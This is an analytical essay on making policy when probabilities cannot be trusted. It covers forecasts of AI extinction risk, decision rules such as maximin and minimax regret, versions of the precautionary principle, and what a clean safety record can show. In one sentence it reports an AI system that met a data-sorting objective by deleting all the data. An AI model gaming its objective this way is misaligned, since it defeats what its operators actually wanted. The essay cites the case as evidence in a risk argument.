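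## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

Every calculation so far has needed a probability of danger. The ten-year example assumes 5%, and Bostrom's formula for the best launch date requires the reader to supply an initial risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI that is worth using. Their view of what a liberal state may impose on people relies on this claim, but the claim also matters to anyone comparing expected losses.

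### The case against the numbers

One way to defend a probability is to point to past cases, as car insurers do when they set premiums from the accident records of similar drivers. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough for this to work. Another way is to reason from a theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impact frequency varies with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of the technical progress and politics that AI risk depends on. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

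Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can justify trusting a forecaster's judgement about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first forecaster scoring better. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

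In this thought experiment, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so nearly all the forecasts are useless for telling the two forecasters apart. Asking only about rare events would work much better. If a forecaster is right to give each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. A track record can therefore show that someone exaggerates rare risks in general. But this takes hundreds of rare events that people can check within a few years, and someone who predicts those well may still be bad at predicting what AI will do.

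The estimates also differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Among the experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more.

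### Forecasts since 2022

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions that had resolved, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts had given 8.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended trusting the superforecasters over the AI experts if these numbers were used at all, and that advice now looks weaker. But this result gives little support to the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views about long-term risk.

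Later estimates are often higher. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked them about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it does so rapidly. These surveys ask about different outcomes, so their figures can't be treated as a trend.

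The disagreement also persists. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%.

A figure of 10% has nonetheless become popular. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", then said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (both quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

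People may agree on a number simply because they have heard it before. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put a question from the AI Impacts surveys to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating estimates in their training data. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that human forecasters may similarly start from the last tournament's medians and adjust them only slightly.

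### Leaving AI alone needs a reason too

Tokson replies that forecasters can use past cases if they divide the catastrophe into parts. AI already beats people at chess and many other narrow tasks, which is some evidence about whether it will one day do so generally. An AI system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all because that was the quickest way, which is some evidence about whether more capable systems will do what people want. Humans and invasive animals have driven many other species to extinction. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

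Splitting the risk into three parts helps two forecasters find where they disagree, but it may not bring their answers closer. If the probability of each part could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product could range from 0.1% to 12.5%. That range is about as wide as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the AI experts' forecasts in the tournament.

Defenders of forecasting also argue that a rough number is clearer than a vague word. One reader might take a "negligible" risk to mean 1% and another to mean one in a million. But people also react very differently to the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

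If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and none of these numbers can be trusted, that is no more reason to leave AI alone than to restrict it. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report a probability and let others decide, but officials still have to decide when scientists have nothing reliable to report. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. The essay argues that when doing nothing is just one of the options, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better.

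Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They could answer that people can sometimes tell which of two policies is riskier without knowing how large either risk is. A driver doesn't need accident statistics to know that worn brakes make a crash more likely. But people who want restrictions can also argue this way without estimating the risk of extinction. They can argue, for example, that releasing untested AI is riskier than releasing tested AI.

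### When the estimate is tiny

Sometimes officials do have a calculated probability, and it is so small that leaving the activity alone looks obviously safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that such a figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, a safety report gives P(X | A), but officials need to know

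P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. These inputs are guesses, but a flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all scrutinized them as closely as the top journals do.

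Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, but they also examine the safety argument for an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Physicists had calculated that the older machine had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps, and if each had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did contain a mistake. The physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was less than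 one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden any danger, but nobody knew that when the accelerator was switched on.

The CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's collider would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When Ord presented this kind of reasoning, Mangano objected that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error to everything, as Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports. Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. Ord and colleagues also point out that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Researchers can also reduce the chance of error. Mangano's study with Steven Giddings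 gives three separate arguments that black holes from the collider would be harmless, so a disaster would require all three to fail.

The correction barely changes an estimate like 10%, and it lowers estimates close to certainty. It matters little unless the stakes are enormous. A one-in-a-million probability is still far below the 2% threshold in the ten-year example, but if the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected loss is 6,500 lives.

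Less extreme estimates can also change a lot if the reasoning behind them is doubtful enough. Suppose an official thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the skeptics who gave 0.12% have made a serious mistake, and that the risk is 10% if they have. The official's overall estimate is then about 2.1%, just above the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters must allow for errors in their models, but they note that no model can supply the extra numbers this requires, so the corrected figure must be a guess. They are right, but an official who relies on the uncorrected 0.12% is also guessing, because using that figure assumes the skeptics have made no serious mistake.

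### Rules for choosing without a probability

Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the ten-year example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 units under free use and 20 under restriction, so maximin favors restriction. It would still favor restriction if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the loss under restriction were 999 units. Tokson avoids the first result by reserving the rule for "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, but deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough estimate of their probability. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner similarly accepts maximin only under certain conditions.

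Maximin also depends on which outcomes people think of. If the technology might be needed to stop a pandemic that would do 1,500 units of harm, the worst outcome now occurs under restriction, so the rule favors free use, however unlikely the pandemic is.

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an outcome and the best that any available policy could have achieved in the same circumstances. In the ten-year example, in each case one of the two policies has a loss of zero, so the regrets equal the losses and the rule selects the same policy as maximin. The two rules can disagree when most of the harm is unavoidable. Suppose other countries will use the technology anyway, so that restriction at home only reduces the harm from 1,000 units to 990. Maximin still favors restriction, because 990 is less than 1,000. But the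 largest regret is 20 under restriction and 10 under free use, so minimax regret favors free use.

Adding an option that nobody will choose can change which policy this rule favors. Suppose the government could also sign a treaty that would lose 200 units if the technology is safe and reduce the harm to 900 if it is dangerous. The largest regret is then 100 under free use, 90 under restriction and 200 under the treaty. The rule now favors restriction over free use, although neither policy has changed and the government isn't going to sign the treaty. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

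Giving every possibility equal weight treats the items on a list evenly, which might seem fairer, but the result depends on how someone writes the list. If the possibilities are "safe" and "dangerous", each gets 50%, and free use has an expected loss of 500 units against 10 for restriction. If someone instead lists 51 ways for the technology to be safe and only one for it to be dangerous, the chance of danger falls to 1.9% and free use has the lower expected loss.

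An official could work with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the official knows only that the chance of danger is between 0.25% and 12%, the range of the middle half of AI experts' estimates in the tournament. The expected loss is then between 2.5 and 120 units under free use, and between 17.6 and 19.95 under restriction.

| How the official uses the range | Free use | Restriction |
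|---|---|---|
| Most favorable probability for each policy | 2.5 | 17.6 |
| Least favorable probability for each policy | 120 | 19.95 |
| Ordinary average of the two ends (6.1%) | 61 | 18.8 |
| Geometric average of the two ends (1.7%) | 17.3 | 19.7 |

A cautious official who compares the least favorable figures will restrict the technology, and an optimistic one who compares the most favorable figures will allow it. If an official mixes the two, free use is better only when the pessimistic figures get less than about 13% of the weight. Averaging the estimates doesn't seem neutral either, because the decision depends on which average the official uses. The geometric average, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is less sensitive to high estimates than the ordinary average, and here it reverses the decision.

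A more modest rule is to change policy only if the new policy would be better at every probability in the range. People who disagree about the odds could all accept such a change. But neither policy is better across this whole range, so the official keeps whichever one is already in force. People could also dispute the range. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and an official who considered only those estimates would find free use better at every one of them.

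### Robust decision-making

These rules choose from a fixed list of policies. Robust decision-making, a method that analysts at the RAND Corporation developed for long-range planning, uses the uncertainty to improve the list. It works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list some candidate policies, the quantities nobody knows, and a measure of success.
2. They use a computer model to see how each policy performs in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, each with a different combination of values for the unknown quantities.
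3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails, for instance by doing much worse than the best alternative.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.
5. When further revisions stop helping, they show the decision-makers the trade-offs that remain.

The ten-year example allows a very small version of this. Suppose an infallible test takes three years and the government acts on the result immediately. The table gives the expected loss of five policies at the two ends of the range.

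| Policy | 0.25% chance of danger | 12% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Free use for ten years | 2.5 | 120 |
| Restriction for ten years | 19.95 | 17.6 |
| Free use until the test result | 0.75 | 36 |
| Restriction until the test result | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Restriction for one year, then free use until the test result | 2.5 | 25.8 |

The government can rule out the two ten-year policies without assuming a particular probability of danger. At every probability in the range, it does better by keeping the same default only until the result arrives.

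Restricting use until the test result does well when danger is likely, but when danger is unlikely, the loss is eight times that of allowing free use until the result. An analyst might therefore let the restriction lapse after a year (the last policy in the table). This change reduces the loss from 6.0 to 2.5 at the low end of the probability range but raises it from 5.3 to 25.8 at the high end.

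Which version is more robust depends on what counts as failure. If a policy fails when it loses over 10 units more than the best alternative, the version that lapses fails in some scenarios, while the version that lasts until the test result fails in none. If a policy fails when it loses more than five times as much as the best alternative, the version that lapses is the only one of the five that never fails. The first standard gives more weight to missed dangers because they cause larger losses in units. The second makes an excessive precaution against a small risk look as bad as a much larger loss elsewhere. Adding scenarios wouldn't settle which standard to use, though it could expose other weaknesses. For example, if officials never lifted the restriction after a clean result, restriction until the test result would lose as much as a ten-year restriction whenever the technology was safe.

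### Policies that help at any probability

Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing measures that help even if the risk is negligible. For some policies, this avoids the problem completely. A government that improves hospitals' defenses against hacking may reduce the harm from a dangerous AI system, and it will also stop ordinary criminals. If the benefits exceed the cost even if no catastrophe would have occurred, people who put the risk at 0.12% and people who put it at 20% can both support the policy without agreeing on how to weigh the two errors.

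But the advice also excludes measures whose only value is in preventing a disaster, and some of those are worth having on every estimate in the range. The duty to register from the earlier calculation costs 0.2 units if the technology is safe and prevents a tenth of the harm if it is dangerous. At a 0.25% chance of danger, it prevents 0.25 units of expected harm at an expected cost of just under 0.2, so it is worth having at every probability from 0.25% to 12%. The advice still excludes it, because at a probability of zero it would cost 0.2 units and prevent no harm. Registration might qualify if it had other uses, such as helping the police trace fraud.

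## What the precautionary principle requires

Officials who cannot get a reliable estimate of how likely a danger is often turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that share the idea that a lack of full proof of serious harm does not justify postponing protection. Environmental treaties have included versions of it since the 1980s, covering subjects from ozone-destroying chemicals to climate change, and people who oppose waiting for evidence often cite it.

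Most versions of the precautionary principle combine a possible harm, some uncertainty about it and a response, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Anyone applying the principle therefore has to decide how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what the response should be. Two well-known texts from the 1990s give different answers.

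### Rio and Wingspread

In 1992, a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro produced the *Rio Declaration*. Under its Principle 15, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread Center in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version, which IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces.

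| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm must be | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| How much evidence there must be | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if science has not fully established some causes and effects |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Someone should take precautionary measures, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |

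The Rio wording removes only one reason for delay. An official dealing with the ten-year example can no longer argue that the technology should stay unrestricted because nobody has proved it dangerous. But they can still argue that restriction costs too much, that the country lacks the means to enforce it, or that it intrudes too far on liberty. Read literally, the text even allows a government to demand 95% certainty, since 95% is not full certainty. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary, paraphrases the principle without the word "full", which makes it much stronger.

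Critics call such a weak principle trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, but regulators have sometimes come close to doing so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, whose possible link to lung disease was often disregarded for lack of scientific proof. The wording is also one-sided. The opposite principle, that lack of full certainty about safety is no reason to postpone a useful technology, would be just as hard to deny. Principle 15 covers only one of these two misuses of uncertainty, presumably because its drafters thought that one did more damage.

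The Wingspread statement goes further by moving the burden of proof. In a text that California's environmental agency included in an appendix (CalEPA 2003), the statement's supporters complain that the public has usually had to prove an activity dangerous, while the law treated companies and their products as "innocent until proven guilty". Moving the burden means that when neither side can prove its case, an activity that would have been allowed is restricted instead. The statement does not specify how much proof of safety would be enough or, therefore, how long a restriction would last. It also does not call for an automatic ban, because it requires an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action.

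### Does a strong version forbid everything?

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a strong version of the principle, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that can lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. This rule would apply to the technology in the ten-year example. But suppose the same technology might also be needed to stop a pandemic. Restricting it could then plausibly lead to a catastrophe too, so the rule also counts against the restriction.

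The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known proponent of the objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, because each carries risks. He thinks people overlook this problem because they tend to focus on one threat at a time. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls this objection, together with the charge that weak versions of the principle are trivial, the dilemma objection.

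Steel defends the principle but rejects several of the usual replies to its critics. One reply is that the context of each use makes a particular danger stand out. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and on this view the growth of resistant bacteria is irrelevant. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious side effect. Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but regulation is a government action, so any harm it causes would also count as harm done.

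A minimum threshold of evidence doesn't by itself keep the principle from contradicting itself. Suppose the principle applies only to catastrophes with at least a 1% chance of happening. If free use has a 5% chance of causing one and a ban has a 2% chance of leaving a pandemic unchecked, both risks are above the threshold, so the principle still rules out both options.

Steel thinks the answer lies in a more precise version of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk. The natural addition is consistency, which requires that a precaution not create risks that would trigger the same version of the principle against it. The total ban in the example fails this test. A license that let a few guarded laboratories use the technology against pandemics might leave only a 0.5% chance of an accident and a 0.5% chance of an unchecked pandemic, which would pass. The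 principle then recommends the license, whereas a cruder version would have forbidden everything.

This seems to me—

a good answer to the charge that a strong principle must contradict itself, but it does not guarantee a recommendation. If even the license had a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe, no policy would pass. Officials would have to raise the evidence threshold or count fewer harms as catastrophic, and they could not do that sensibly without comparing the accident with the pandemic.

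### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made a more formal attack, with two theorems meant to show that no version of the principle is a reasonable rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. As Boyer-Kassem explains, the more powerful theorem shows that these four conditions contradict one another:

1. **Precaution.** If two policies could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one policy is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other policy is better.
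2. **Archimedes.** If a policy's ordinary results get worse, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
3. **Dominance.** If one policy turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, the second is not preferable to the first.
4. **Total order.** Any two policies can be ranked, and the rankings fit together without cycles.

The first two conditions cause most of the trouble. Suppose one policy has a 3% chance of catastrophe and otherwise mostly excellent results, and a new policy has ordinary results that are merely adequate. Under the Archimedes condition, some lower chance of catastrophe, say 1%, makes the new policy exactly as good as the old one. But if a fall from 3% to 1% is large enough for the precaution condition to apply, the new policy must be better, which contradicts the two being equally good.

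Peterson concludes that we should reject the precaution condition. Boyer-Kassem would instead reject the Archimedes condition, because people who accept the precaution condition think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them. He also objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, while the precautionary principle may matter most when nobody can make one.

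His third objection is that the precaution condition counts only each policy's most likely route to disaster. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking, and one repair method would kill the crew in a single scenario with a 10% chance. Another would kill them in any of five scenarios, each with a 4% chance. The condition favors the second method because 4% is lower than 10%, although that method is twice as likely to kill the crew overall.

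*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) repairs the theorem by adding up all the scenarios that lead to the same catastrophe, so the leak is no longer a counterexample. The repaired version also works when people cannot rank every pair of policies or compare every pair of probabilities. It needs only a precaution condition and the assumption that, in at least one case, a policy with a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Anyone who accepts that assumption has to reject the precaution condition.

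The result is sound, but it counts against fewer versions of the principle than Peterson suggests. Rio calls only for cost-effective measures, so it seems to allow a government to accept a higher chance of catastrophe when lowering that chance would cost too much. The theorem rules out combining an absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe with ordinary trade-offs, but logic alone cannot determine which to give up. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves related results and notes that their interpretation depends on a person's views and commitments. People who accept the loss table in the ten-year example have already chosen ordinary trade-offs over the absolute priority.

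Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning in turn. Officials first keep only the policies that are best at some probability they consider reasonable, then choose the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If those probabilities range from 0.25% to 12%, free use is best at the low end and restriction at the high end, so officials keep both. They then choose restriction, because its worst-case expected loss is 19.95 units, compared with 120 for free use.

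The order of the steps can change which option is chosen. Suppose a shield would make the technology harmless but impose a loss of 19.7 units whether or not it was needed. Its worst expected loss is slightly smaller than that of restriction, so a purely cautious official would choose it. But at every probability in the range, either free use or restriction has a lower expected loss than the shield, so Stewart's rule discards the shield in the first round. Other philosophers reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first. Choosing between the two orders requires deciding how much priority precaution deserves.

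### When the worst case should decide

Caution doesn't always favor intervention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, maximin, which compares worst outcomes, favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst loss is 12 without treatment and 17 with it. Minimax regret, which compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the other, favors treatment, because that difference is at most 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, while others defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

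Stephen Gardiner also builds his version on maximin, but he limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious policy guarantees.
3. The policies that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

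Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks the dispute over climate change is about whether these conditions hold, not about whether the principle is right.

The ten-year example meets the first condition if nobody can defend the 5% figure, and most people would agree that it meets the third. Whether it meets the second depends on what people want. Someone who uses the technology for entertainment may care little about losing it, but someone with a terminal illness who hopes it will lead to a cure cares a great deal. Gardiner's rule therefore removes the need to compare the two errors only where the people affected already agree that they would lose little from a false alarm.

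Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution sacrifices almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many rules recommend it, including rules that disagree with maximin in other cases, so the easy cases give little guidance about the hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) gives reasons to doubt that Gardiner's rule even matches people's intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that a variety of practices from navigation do better. Still, a rule for easy cases is worth having if governments sometimes get those cases wrong.

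### Repeated risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) limit the principle differently in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They reserve it for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local and recoverable harms.

Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after n exposures is

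1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and approaches 100% as exposures continue. Each risk might look reasonable alone, but the reasoning that justifies taking it would also justify taking the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

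The formula shows a weakness in judging technologies one at a time. In the earlier example of testing 1,000 technologies, those that passed the better test had about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, and permitting each one was reasonable. If a government permits 50 of them, there is about a 42% chance that at least one is dangerous. That can still be the right policy if society recovers from each catastrophe, but it would be a terrible one if society could not recover from the first.

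But ruin is inevitable only if the exposures continue and the risk does not shrink fast enough. If each exposure were half as risky as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000. People who learn from early exposures might therefore keep the total small, if they survive those exposures. The argument is also weaker against a one-time decision.

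Taleb and colleagues add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. In the threshold formula, an infinite loss from a missed danger puts the threshold at zero. But if restriction also carries some chance of ruin, both policies have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't show which is better, even if one has a 1% chance of ruin and the other 50%. Assuming a very large but finite loss, which includes everything people would otherwise have gained in later years, supports much the same caution without this problem.

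Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that the principle would paralyze decisions by pointing out that a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not endanger humanity. Local mistakes can also help others learn. In their view, small-scale nuclear power falls outside the principle because its risks are local and well studied, while genetically modified crops fall under it because they spread, crossbreed with wild plants and enter much of the food supply. If a crop can spread everywhere, so can a flaw in it, but this doesn't show that any likely flaw would be ruinous. People who see the crops as a remedy for hunger would want evidence of that before giving them up. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the appeal to famine as deceitful, partly because they blame hunger on bad policy, but their explanation of hunger is a factual claim that needs its own defense.

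### The principle's own threshold

Every workable version of the principle needs an evidence threshold below proof, or it would permit the delay it is supposed to prevent. The threshold must also be higher than mere possibility, because almost any policy, including the precaution itself, could conceivably lead to disaster. Taleb and colleagues exclude risks that nature has run trillions of times without ruin, and Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic. According to IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, a participant at Wingspread spoke of a "reasonable suspicion".

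The philosopher David Resnik requires a threat to be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments support it, such as an analogy with a known hazard or a mechanism that fits established theory. He does not require a minimum probability, and he allows that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. He balances this low bar by asking only for reasonable measures, meaning ones that are effective, proportionate and worth their cost. The evidence threshold and the response therefore have to be chosen together. For example, a suspicion too weak to justify a ban may still justify a registration requirement.

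For anyone who minimizes expected loss, a probability threshold for taking precautions implies how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. A threshold of one in 1,000, for example, is right only if a missed danger is 999 times as bad. A precautionary rule is therefore just as value-laden as the demand for 95% certainty. Steel accepts this and links the precautionary principle to the argument from inductive risk.

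A low threshold isn't necessarily biased, though. The 2% threshold in the ten-year example gives equal weight to each unit of loss, whatever its source. With the same possible losses, a 0.1% threshold would give extra weight to those from missed dangers.

Some people might also want a lower threshold because they think worse scenarios deserve more weight, even when the probabilities are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, bases precaution on this view, called risk-avoidance. If an official weighted the catastrophe at twice its probability, the threshold in the example would fall from about 2% to about 1%. That official could agree with everyone else about how bad each outcome is and still want to restrict the technology at a lower probability of catastrophe.

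### Stating the weighting openly

Supporters of the principle at least admit that they weigh missed dangers against false alarms, while people who wait "for the evidence" often deny doing so. This openness is an advantage when the weighting is specific. If a government announces that it treats a missed danger as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a critic can accept all its data and argue for a ratio of 10. The critic has no such ratio to dispute if an official says only that the evidence is insufficient.

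Most versions of the precautionary principle don't openly state a threshold for action. Terms such as "serious", "plausible" and "cost-effective" leave the weighting to whoever applies them, so two officials could cite Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration in support of different thresholds, such as 1% and 20%. A government that waits for evidence could also publish its threshold, so openness isn't unique to precaution.

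The weighting is harder still to see when people build it into their beliefs. Peterson thinks the principle may have a role in guiding beliefs even though it fails as a rule for action. One version of this idea, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Hans Jonas, gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics answer that discounting evidence in one direction will distort people's picture of the world. It can also lead to double counting, when an adviser and an official both allow for the same error. An official could be just as cautious, and make the reason clear to everyone, by lowering the threshold for action and leaving the estimate alone.

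The vagueness of the Rio wording was politically useful, however, because governments could endorse it without agreeing on how serious a harm must be or how much a precaution may cost. A declaration that fixed the ratio at 50 to one would probably have won less support. Stating the values in a precautionary rule more precisely makes the rule easier to criticize and may make it harder for people with different values to accept.

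## Whether the evidence will come, and who produces it

A government can publish how it weighs the two errors and still wait forever if no evidence arrives that could meet its threshold. This is a minor worry for most hazards, because people fall ill or machines break, someone counts the cases, and the estimate improves. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no cases to count, so the evidence has to come from the years without one, from tests, or from people who know how the technology works, who often have a stake in the answer.

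### What a clean record can show

Suppose each use of a technology has the same unknown probability p of failure, and n independent uses have gone by without one. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher risk would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

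because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 6%, but not one of 3%. Showing by track record alone that a risk is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trouble-free trials.

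The space shuttle had nothing like that record when *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues write that nine successful launches before the disaster made people less attentive to safety warnings. Those nine were *Challenger*'s own flights, and the whole fleet had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. Nine flights without a loss put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 28%, and 24 put it at about 12%.

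The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. The 24 successful flights before the accident were weak evidence for choosing between these figures, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. Someone who started with equal confidence in both figures would have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. After Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, the same person would have favored the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to one. Supporting the managers' figure with successful flights alone would have taken about 300,000 of them, or one a day for 820 years.

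One accident was therefore far more informative than 24 successes. A government that waits for experience to settle a dispute like this one may be waiting for the accident. Waiting can be acceptable when people will survive the first accident and learn from it, as they do with most machines, but it is a poor plan for a catastrophe that would leave few people to apply the lesson.

Evidence of safety also accumulates slowly when each year adds only one observation for the whole world. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the same rule, some eighty years without such use can't exclude an annual risk of nearly 4%.

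Still, officials can make a different mistake by treating the upper bound as an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire when someone uses them in a further decision. A person who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would put the shuttle's risk after 24 clean flights at 1/26, or 3.8%, about a third of the 12% upper bound. An official who used 12% and also lowered the threshold for action would be counting the same caution twice.

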